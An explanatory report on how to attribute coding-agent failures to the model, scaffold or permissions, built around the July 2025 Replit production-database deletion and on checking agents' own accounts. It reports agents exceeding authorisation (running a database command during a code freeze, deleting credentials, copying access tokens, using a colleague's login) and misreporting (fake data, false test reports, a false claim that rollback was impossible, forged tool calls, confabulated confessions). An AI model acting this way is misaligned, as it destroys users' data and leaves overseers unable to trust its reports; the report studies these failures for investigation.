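# Investigating AI coding agent failures: model, scaffold or permissions

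## The parts of a coding agent and how each can fail

A coding agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it read files, run commands and act on other systems. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, set up servers and change databases, often without checking each command before it runs. When an agent deletes something it should have kept, the fault may lie in the model that chose the command, the software around the model, or the access the agent had. It is hard for investigators to tell these apart because every command depends on all three.

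In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 problem reports that users of coding models had filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. They confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work, rated 326 of those high or critical in severity, and counted 170 that involved data loss. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show that serious harm can happen without an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the danger to the shift from tools that proposed code, which a person could reject, to agents that can change the files or the server before anyone steps in.

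### One command through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to `README.md`, the file that introduces a project.

The surrounding software, called the scaffold, first builds the model's input. This input contains general instructions, a list of tools the model can call, which folders are writable, when to ask for approval, any standing instructions the user has saved, the current folder, and finally the user's sentence.

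The model reads all this and produces text. In Bolin's example, the text includes reasoning and a request to call a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which would print the file's contents. The command has not run yet, because the model can only request it and cannot open the file itself.

Next the scaffold checks the request against its rules. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rival agent, `cat` is on a built-in list of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt, whereas `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, can prompt the user for approval. If the request passes, the scaffold hands the command to the operating system, which applies its own rules about what this account may read and returns either the text of the file or an error. The scaffold adds the result to everything that came before and sends it all back to the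 model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

At each step, the model has only what the scaffold sends it. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. This is called compaction, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that it may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An investigator therefore can't tell what the model received from the user's messages alone.

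A coding agent runs a command that wipes a database the same way it runs `cat README.md`. The model has to propose the command and the scaffold has to pass it on. For the wipe to succeed, the database also has to accept the login.

### What the terms mean

The model is the trained network that reads text and chooses the next action. The scaffold builds the model's input, offers it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Many writers call the scaffold a harness, and the choice of term doesn't affect an investigation. Some use "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts and "harness" for the software that carries out the run, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) abandons that distinction because a running agent keeps rebuilding the contents of its scaffold.

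Permissions are what the agent's credentials, file access and approval settings technically allow it to do, whoever granted them. They can be very wide. For example, Anthropic tells users that Claude Code has access to any terminal command they could run. Authorisation is what the user or organisation meant the agent to do, and it may be much narrower.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, illustrate the gap with a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The agent can delete all five, but the request covers only the junk. Three of the four agents in their illustration destroyed the credentials. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorises "explicitly or implicitly" and also either changes something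 or reads something sensitive. This definition doesn't depend on permissions, so an action can be overeager even when the agent has the technical right to take it.

"Implicitly" is hard to apply because users rarely list what is off limits, so somebody has to judge afterwards what they meant. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, judge this by what a reasonable user would expect. They cite OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that in some cases "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". In one case, a user had asked only that a job be kept alive, and the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it.

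A production database is the live database that users and the business depend on. Environment separation means keeping development, testing and production systems apart so that work on one cannot change another. The practice is much older than coding agents. *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a Georgia Technology Authority standard for state government computing, requires a logical or physical division between environments and different passwords for each. Developers must have either no access to production or access limited to troubleshooting, with all activity recorded. An agent using a developer's login has the same access to each environment as the developer.

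A code freeze is a period in which no changes may be made. An organisation can enforce one in software, for instance by withdrawing write access, or only announce it. According to Anthropic, written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not alter what Claude Code allows. Telling an agent that the code is frozen therefore narrows its authorisation but leaves its permissions unchanged. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, so it matters whether that freeze was enforced in software or only announced.

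A confirmation gate is a check outside the model that stops a risky command until a person or a rule approves it. One way to build a gate is with a hook, a small program that the scaffold runs at a fixed point in the loop. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply-chain security, explains that a hook that runs before a tool call can block it, and the model then receives the hook's message instead of a result. The hook runs regardless of how the model judges the command. A gate can still miss commands it was meant to stop. Anthropic warns that a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` will miss the same push written as `git -C . push`.

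### Who controls what

| Part | Who usually controls it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | Training, and which versions are on offer |
| Scaffold | Tool maker | Built-in instructions, tools, handling of long histories, available gates, default settings |
| Environment | Hosting platform, or the organisation running its own servers | Separation of test from production, backups, what each credential opens |
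| Task and settings | User and their organisation | The request, standing instructions, approval mode, credentials handed to the agent |

Real arrangements are less tidy than the table. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and Claude Code, so two rows can belong to one company. Permissions can involve three rows, because a hosting platform may issue the credential, a tool maker may choose the default approval mode, and a user may loosen it. A user who has never opened the settings is working with permissions someone else chose. According to Anthropic's glossary, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions in place of the user. Administrators can also impose organisation-wide settings that individual users cannot override.

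*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) distinguishes the configuration files that developers write, which control what the agent is told, from the scaffold's architecture, which determines how the agent processes it. If a user's rule had no effect, the rule may have been badly written or the scaffold may have handled it badly, and a different person would need to fix each problem. More generally, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that when several actors are involved in an agent's lifecycle, accountability becomes diffuse unless they clearly agree who is responsible for what.

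### Pure faults and a joint one

Some invented cases show what a fault in a single part would look like.

A developer asks an agent to delete the temporary files in a folder called `build/tmp`. The scaffold passes the model the request and an accurate listing of the project. The agent's account can delete files within the project. The model proposes deleting the whole of `build`, which also holds settings that someone wrote by hand. This is a model fault, because the input contained everything needed for the right answer and the access was reasonable for the job.

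Now suppose the model asks to delete everything in the working folder and correctly names that folder as `build/tmp`. A bug in the scaffold drops the folder name, so the command runs at the top of the project instead. The scaffold is at fault, and a record of the model's output would immediately show that the model named the right folder.

Suppose an administrator has stored the production login under the name "test", and a developer asks the agent to reset the test database. The two databases look alike from inside. The model writes a correct reset command with the "test" login, and the scaffold runs it as written, which deletes the customer records. This is a permissions fault because the login gave the agent access to the production database, which it should not have had.

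Scaffold faults are probably the easiest of these to miss. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when an agent gets worse after a scaffold update, users consistently blame the model. To isolate the scaffold's effect, they held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly double the tokens and tool calls. This shows that an agent's behaviour can change substantially even when the model stays the same, though the study tested bug fixing rather than accidents, so it is not direct evidence about deletions.

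In a more realistic case, a developer tells the agent at the start of a long session that the customer database is frozen. Hours later, the scaffold compacts the conversation, and the summary omits the freeze. A change to a table then fails on the database the agent is connected to. The model assumes, without checking, that this is a disposable copy and proposes dropping the table and rebuilding it. The login is for production and has permission to drop tables, and no gate blocks the command.

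The loss required a failure in each part. If the summary had included the freeze, the model would have stopped. If the model had looked up the database's name, it would have found the word "production". If the login had been read-only, the database would have rejected the command. We can stipulate these outcomes because the case is invented, but in a real case each would be a hypothesis that somebody has to test.

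### Why "the AI did it" and "the user gave it access" can both be true

The developer and the tool maker might argue over that table. The developer could point out that the agent ordered a deletion nobody asked for, and the tool maker could reply that the developer supplied the login. The two statements are compatible, because the developer is explaining where the command came from and the tool maker is explaining why the database executed it.

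IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Harm of this kind requires both the permission to take a damaging action, such as dropping a table, and a rash decision to take it. If the agent lacks the permission, the attempt only produces an error message.

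Security authorities tend to emphasise permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. Privileges do seem to determine the worst an agent can do, but they only partly explain how often it does harm. Qu and colleagues found that a single model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the scaffold, and that changing the model within one scaffold could shift the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. The rates were lowest with the scaffold that stops to ask before continuing.

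The claim that "the user gave it access" can also be false. In one of Lim and Neo's test scenarios, the agent's own credential is rejected but a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file, so the agent could take it and have access that nobody gave it.

### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents the most developed general scheme for sorting such causes. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from the final mistake back to the conditions that led to it. The paper also lists the records needed to apply the scheme.

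System factors are the aspects of development and design that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's built-in instructions, and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment and cover how the task was defined, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are failures during the run itself, which Ezell and colleagues divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. These errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The term "cognitive" describes visible flaws in output and behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

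The division into model, scaffold and permissions fits this scheme only roughly. The model's training is a system factor, while its bad choice during the incident is a cognitive error. The scaffold is mostly a system factor. Permissions are mostly contextual, under the heading of "excessive tool access", but Ezell and colleagues discuss such access chiefly as something an attacker could exploit, and the fuller list of causes in their appendix omits it. An investigator using that list as a checklist for an accidental deletion could overlook permissions.

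A cognitive label also does not establish which part of the agent caused a failure. In the invented case of the lost freeze, the agent failed to account for a crucial instruction, which looks like an error of observation. But the scaffold caused that error, because the instruction was no longer in the model's input.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and contextual factors "can sometimes blur". They give the example of a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour in training, which is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They also describe an agent that cannot see all the error messages from its commands as a scaffolding problem in one place and as a tool problem, which counts as contextual, in another. They advise classifying a factor wherever it best helps to identify a fix, and under both headings if necessary. For a coding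 agent, that usually means asking who could have changed the thing that failed.

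## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, which organises an online community and events for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he tried to build a commercial application on Replit without a developer. He described what he wanted in ordinary English and let Replit's agent write the code, a practice called vibe coding. Lemkin posted about the trial almost daily, often with screenshots of the agent's messages, and most of the public evidence about the deletion comes from those posts.

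### Invented data and false test reports

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) has the most complete timeline. On 12 July Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype within hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan after three and a half days on his latest project. Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that describes this project as a front end for a database of business contacts.

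Lemkin then complained that the agent had spent a day covering up bugs with fake data and reports. It had also misreported the result of a unit test, an automated check on one small part of a program. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that one report on the system's performance falsely described almost everything as working. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the model called it "deliberate fabrication", according to JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. That answer came from the same model and doesn't establish what caused the false reports.

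Some later summaries changed the order of events. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the fake data as an attempt to cover up the deletion. In The Register's account, the fake data came before the deletion. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin also mentions finding a database of 4,000 fictional people, but he doesn't say when.

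### The freeze

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, at least partly in writing. A project file called `replit.md`, which held standing instructions for the agent, prohibited any change without explicit permission. According to heise online, it also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* states that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a code freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken a new freeze within seconds of his posting about the problem.

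It is less clear what the freeze covered when the data disappeared. In Fast Company's version, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and later came back to find the records gone. In the version JikGuard reposted, he set the freeze and went to bed, and the next day the agent rewrote and much improved several core pages before it deleted the database. If Lemkin was accepting new pages that day, he was allowing some changes, and an investigator would need his prompts to know which. The Stack points out that he didn't publish them in full.

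The same problem affects the best-known detail of the case, Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr's account connects them with the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin saying he told the agent eleven times "not to do this", directly after describing the 4,000 invented people, so he may have been talking about fake data.

### The agent's messages about the deletion

Lemkin announced the deletion on X on 18 July. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places the discovery on day 9 of the trial, but counting from a "Day 7" post dated 17 July would put day 9 on 19 July, after the announcement. The loss could have happened on 17 or 18 July, or earlier.

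80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces the messages at greatest length. In the first, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty. It suggested that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". Lemkin at first assumed the same timing, writing that there would be hell to pay if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now".

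The agent then gave a different explanation. It wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" on seeing an empty database, and that it had thought the command safe because Drizzle, which manages the database's structure, had reported "No changes detected". It then quoted the rule in `replit.md` and admitted breaking it. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and put the loss at 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin's question had already stated what the agent agreed to, which is one reason to treat an agent's confession as weak evidence.

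The agent could not have counted the missing records in an empty database, so it must have taken its figures from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier in the session, or made them up. They may well be right, and SaaStr repeats them as fact. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the application for about nine days. The phrase makes sense only if it refers to the time SaaStr had spent collecting the contacts.

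### Recovery and Replit's response

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

Replit had offered database rollback for at least two months. In May, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, explained that each saved checkpoint covered the data as well as the code. SaaStr says the agent made its mistake because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That is plausible, but SaaStr was a customer and could not directly see what the scaffold gave the model.

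Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. None of these accounts gives the number of records restored, and all of them conflict with the OECD entry, which refers to "permanent data loss". heise online reports that the application was a demo containing real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X on 20 July that a "@Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes his promise of a refund and a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened". Masad also wrote that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the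 agent without risking their code.

In its announcement of the new databases, excerpted by the aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data". A spokesperson told The Cyber Express, in *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), that separation had always been possible but had "required manual configuration by the developer". Both can be true if the single database was only the default. Lemkin hadn't known about this setup. In its own account, under the words "Our fault?", SaaStr admits that the team never imagined preview and development would share one database. Lemkin said of the agent's access to production that he "didn't give it permission or ever know it had permission".

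### What each fact rests on

None of the facts below is based on a published log. Where the last column gives the agent's own text, Lemkin's screenshots are good evidence that the agent wrote it, but not that it is true.

| Fact | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented data and misreported a test before the deletion | The Register, quoting Lemkin | User's report |
| `replit.md` barred changes without explicit permission | 80 Level, heise online | Agent's own text |
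| A freeze was in force when the data disappeared | Tom's Hardware | User's report, with which the agent agreed |
| The database already appeared empty before the command | 80 Level | Agent's own text |
| The agent ran `npm run db:push` after "No changes detected" | 80 Level | Agent's own text |
| An agent working in development deleted production data | Athrappully, quoting Masad | Company statement |
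| The loss covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Tom's Hardware, SaaStr | Agent's own text, later repeated by the user |
| The model was Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 | heise online | Apparently the user's report; The Stack differs |
| One database served preview, testing and production | heise online, SaaStr, PulseAugur | User's report; company statement for development and live data |
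| Developers could separate the databases by hand | The Cyber Express | Company statement |
| Rollback was impossible | The Register | Agent's own text, and false |
| Rollback worked | The Register, quoting Lemkin | User's report |

Which model was in use when the database was deleted is among the least certain facts of the incident. heise online writes that Lemkin was "apparently" using Sonnet 4 by then instead of the larger Opus 4, for reasons of cost and performance. The Stack reports that his project used a combination of the two. Both are Anthropic models, but an investigator testing whether the model was at fault would need to know which one proposed the command.

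### When the data disappeared

Most retellings treat `npm run db:push` as the command that deleted the database. The agent's own account fits that reading badly.

`npm run` starts a script that the project has defined under a given name. The name `db:push` and the agent's mention of Drizzle suggest that this script called `drizzle-kit push`, though the press accounts don't reproduce the script itself. Drizzle documents the push as four steps:

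1. Read the project's schema files, which describe the tables and columns the database ought to have.
2. Read the structure that the database actually has.
3. Compare the two and write SQL commands, the instructions a database executes, to remove the differences.
4. Run those commands on the database.

The push compares the database's structure with the schema file and ignores the rows. Suppose the file describes a table called `executives` with columns for name and company. If the database already has that table, the push finds no difference and runs no SQL, whether the table holds 1,206 rows or none. If the table were missing, the push would create it.

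A push can destroy data when the database's structure differs from the schema file. If someone removed the company column from the schema file, a push would drop that column and everything in it from the database. Drizzle's documentation describes a `force` option, which automatically accepts all "data-loss statements". Drizzle's *List of commands* also includes a `strict` option, which makes the tool ask for approval before every push. It is not publicly known which options Lemkin's project used.

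The following is inference from the documentation and the agent's messages. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, and Drizzle then correctly found no changes to make, the push did not delete the records. They were already missing from tables that still had the expected columns. On this reading, the agent broke the freeze by running the command, but the command did no damage, and something not mentioned in the confession caused the loss.

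An earlier action by the same agent might have emptied the tables. If one push removed the tables and another created them again, they would have the right structure but no rows, which is the state the agent described. A test that cleared the tables before running would have the same effect. According to The Register, Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. That makes this explanation plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it happened here. A fault in the application's own code could also have emptied the tables.

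There are also good reasons to doubt this reading. The agent wrote that it saw "No changes detected" before deciding that the command was safe, which suggests that the message came from an earlier run. If the schema file changed after that run, the next push could have been destructive. The script may also have done more than push. The data could even have survived until the agent acted, since a badly written query or a failed connection can make a full table look empty.

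In another message, the agent wrote that Lemkin immediately replied "No" and "Stop" when it was "already too late", which suggests that the data was lost during a live session. If that account is accurate, Lemkin was present when the command ran, but the command may not have removed the data. Masad's statement is the best evidence that an agent was responsible, but he specified neither a command nor a time, so the data could have been deleted earlier. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database and would have found that "it was wrong". He may have meant only that the data turned out to be recoverable.

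The timing also matters to SaaStr's accusation that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent's first message suggested that "something happened", which was seriously misleading if the agent had just wiped the database, but a reasonable report of what it had found if the data was already gone.

Later retellings have made the gap harder to see. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, Lemkin gives what he calls the exact message he received, in which the agent panicked at an empty database and "deleted everything". This version omits both the push and Drizzle's report, so a reader who starts there would have no reason to ask whether the named command could have caused the loss.

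Replit could probably have settled the matter by opening the database as it stood just before the push and counting the rows. Soto writes that Neon typically kept a database's full history of changes for up to seven days and could recreate its state at an exact moment within that period. This is a general description and doesn't confirm that Replit had such a history for Lemkin's database, but the successful rollback makes it likely.

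### Whether Replit published its findings

Masad promised a post-mortem on 20 July, and The Cyber Express reported soon afterwards that one was under way. It is unclear whether Replit published it. The press reports from that week rely on Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's posts. SaaStr's later articles discuss the incident at length without citing any findings from Replit, which would be a little surprising if the company had released a detailed account. Replit did announce separate databases and the planning mode, but those announcements describe product features and don't show which command removed the data.

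A post-mortem may still exist, either in public or inside the company. An investigator should ask Replit for it, along with the agent's trajectory and the database history. The investigator could also check Fast Company's article, which, according to its title, gives Masad's version of "what really happened".

### Candidate faults

The model may be at fault because, by the agent's own account, it proposed a command that could change the database despite a written rule to ask first. This would be a fault even if the push turned out to be harmless, since a suddenly empty database is a reason to stop and tell the user. The false statement about rollback and the earlier false test reports may also be model faults. All of this assumes that the model had the rule in its input when it chose the command. The agent quoted `replit.md` afterwards, which shows only that the text was available by then.

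The scaffold could still have been at fault. Lemkin had worked with the agent for about 100 hours, and the scaffold may have shortened or dropped earlier instructions. If SaaStr is right about the missing documentation, the scaffold also left the model without reliable information about rollback. Database commands also seem to have had no confirmation gate. With one, Lemkin could have refused the push before it ran, though this would have saved the records only if they still existed.

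The permissions allowed an agent in a development session to change the database that held the live records. Replit had made a shared database the default, and Lemkin had not set up a separate one, apparently because he didn't know he needed to. This candidate cause depends less on the timing than the others do. If an earlier command from the agent or a careless test cleared the tables, the shared database would still explain how work in development reached the live data, but it would not explain a loss that began in the live application.

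## Securing the records and checking the agent's own account

Neon typically kept a database's history for up to seven days, so an investigation of the Replit deletion that began two weeks later might have found the best evidence gone. Other records are lost as soon as someone closes a window. Investigators should therefore collect records in the order they will disappear, and ask the agent for its account last.

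### Collecting the evidence in order

The investigator should first stop the session, without asking the agent to repair anything. To attempt a repair, the agent would run more commands with the same credentials, and any of them could overwrite evidence of what caused the loss. A repair would also lengthen the conversation, which can trigger compaction. If the agent runs on a temporary cloud machine, shutting that machine down may erase its files, so the investigator should copy the disk first. But if harm is still under way, for example because a background process is deleting files, cutting off access matters more than preserving evidence.

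Hasty cleanup can also go wrong. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university laboratory that installed 107 components of a tool hours after acknowledging an instruction to leave the tool alone. A second agent, assigned to review the first, removed one package about 18 hours later and missed the rest. Only a forensic review three days after the incident found the 107 extra folders, along with a damaged registry file that no longer listed any of the laboratory's own 17 components. Cuadros and Maiga recommend comparing the file system and the registry with their earlier state, which is much easier if someone copies the disk before cleanup starts.

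The next record to copy is the trajectory, including everything the scaffold sent to the model and any compaction summaries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the scaffold records tool calls as the agent makes them, so the agent does not compose this part of the record. That makes it better evidence than the agent's prose, but an agent with wide file access may be able to alter it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation that found forged tool calls in about 7% of transcripts, after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

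Database, cloud and shell logs record what other systems did with the agent's commands, which can differ from what the trajectory contains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how an action can take effect outside the agent without the system saving the result. For example, if a connection drops just after a database executes a deletion, the trajectory may hold only an error message. The investigator can also use the database's log to tell the agent's commands from those of the live application, if the two used different logins. Some databases don't log individual commands unless an administrator has switched this on. If logging was off, the investigator needs the change history or a backup from before the incident.

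The investigator should then record the exact versions of the model and the scaffold, the system prompt (the tool maker's built-in instructions), the user's settings and the approval mode. Many tools update themselves, so the version installed a week later may differ from the one that ran. Agents can also carry material from one session to the next. Saved memories, skills and workflow rules can all shape later decisions, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The investigator should include them in the same copy because a new session may rewrite them.

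The final step is to list every credential the agent could reach, including those it did not use. Some may be in project files, and others in command-line tools where the user has already logged in. The list should include who issued each credential and what it gave access to on the day of the incident, because an administrator may later narrow that access without leaving a record of the earlier scope.

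| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can confirm or exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Working folder and running processes | User, or the platform running the session | Scaffold: whether the command ran in the folder the model named |
| Full trajectory, with compaction summaries | User's machine or tool maker | Model: whether its input contained the rule it broke. Scaffold: whether it dropped the rule or altered the command |
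| Unsummarised reasoning text | Model developer, if it kept any | Model: whether it had written down the risk before acting |
| Database history and audit log | Hosting platform or the organisation | All three: whether the agent's command caused the loss at all. Permissions: which login the command used |
| Cloud and shell logs | Cloud provider, or the organisation | Scaffold: whether the command that ran matches the one the model proposed |
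| Model version and runtime settings | Model developer or tool maker | Model: whether a later test uses the same one |
| Scaffold version, system prompt, saved memories | Tool maker and user | Scaffold: whether an update or an old note changed the model's input |
| Approval mode and its history | User or administrator | Permissions: whether a gate was on, and who turned it off |
| Credentials within reach | User, organisation and hosting platform | Permissions: whether the agent could change production. A read-only login excludes that route |

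### What developers and deployers should keep

Many of these records are on servers that neither the user nor the investigator controls. Ezell and colleagues group what investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They separate what an incident report should include from what companies should retain and hand over on request, because full logs contain private data.

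Under the proposal, an incident report would give the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and runtime details such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It would also describe each tool the agent had, including the actions the tool allows, the services it gives access to and whether it needs a login. The report can include activity logs in redacted form.

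Developers and deployers should keep much more than this. Ezell and colleagues ask for the timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and every scaffold component, so that an investigator can see where an instruction disappeared or a command changed. They also want change logs for both scaffold code and training. For each tool, companies should record what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, and how the agent gained access, whether through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. They should also record the tool's state before, during and after the interaction. For a deleted database, that would include the number of rows before and after the command.

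How long these records survive depends on the company. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that companies extend once an investigation looks necessary. An investigator can't count on an extension, so they should ask the company in writing, on the first day, to preserve the logs. The request should include the conversation's identifier, which OpenAI, for one, can use to find the matching logs.

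Public reports rarely contain any of this material. Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that they lack activity logs, system details and tool information. Companies have the data but little incentive to publish what it reveals. In the Replit case, the public saw only the messages that Lemkin chose to post, a small part of one activity log. Without fuller records, people tend to rely on the agent's own explanation, because it is detailed, easy to quote and available within seconds.

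### Why a confession is new text

When somebody asks an agent why it deleted a database, the scaffold sends the model the conversation so far with the new question at the end, and the model generates an answer. The model has no record of the earlier decision except the text still in the conversation. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" was generated in this way.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. Shkolnikov told two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". At that point, each model's transcript, and therefore its state, was identical in every run, so any choice already made would have been the same in every run. Yet when he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, so the models were not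 reporting an earlier choice, because they had not made one.

When Shkolnikov instead wrote the secret choice into the conversation beforehand, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability, and in a separate check they recovered it in all 160 cases. He also found that once a choice was in the conversation, the models' explanations followed it. An agent can thus explain a deletion fluently by reading back its own command and supplying a reason that fits. The experiment shows that such an explanation can't establish that the reason existed earlier, but it doesn't show that every such reason is false.

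The wording of the question also matters. In the laboratory incident, the agent first reported to its reviewer, without prompting, that the installation had failed because a required program was missing. Cuadros and Maiga later put structured questions to the same agent, and it described a "catastrophic error" in which it had overridden a direct order. They conclude that investigators should use structured questions and not rely on unprompted reports. Structured questions do seem to get more detail, but the added detail may not be accurate. The questions came from the person whose instructions the agent had ignored, and the answers read much like his analysis.

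*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how readily models accept a false account of what they did. Fifteen models each picked the better of two responses. Wu then calmly told them that they had picked the other one and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. When Wu removed the models' reasoning from the conversation and left only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught almost every switch. This suggests that some agents will be easier to mislead about their own actions after compaction, which can remove such reasoning.

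Pressure had a larger effect than misinformation. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but pushed it to change its mind, and the median rate of giving way across thirteen models was 91.4%. Lemkin's leading question to the Replit agent mixed the two, since it supplied the facts and was plainly angry. Models can also apologise for things they did not do. In one example from *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers covertly replaced a word in a model's answer with "rowboat", and the model said it had meant something else and added "My mistake!"

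### How far explanations match behaviour

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the output. No one can observe that process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that different proxies can lead to different conclusions and calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

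The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly altered case, once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs and scored each model by the share of the possible improvement that its explanations delivered:

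gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanations and 84% with them, the gain would be 4 points out of a possible 20, or 20%. The actual gains ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

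However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the altered case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Other work is mixed on whether models can reliably explain their own outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that their explanations can vary between identical runs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name edits to the input that would change their answer, and found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend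 in two open model families, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but no clear trend among proprietary models, so an investigator can't assume that a bigger or newer model gives a more reliable account.

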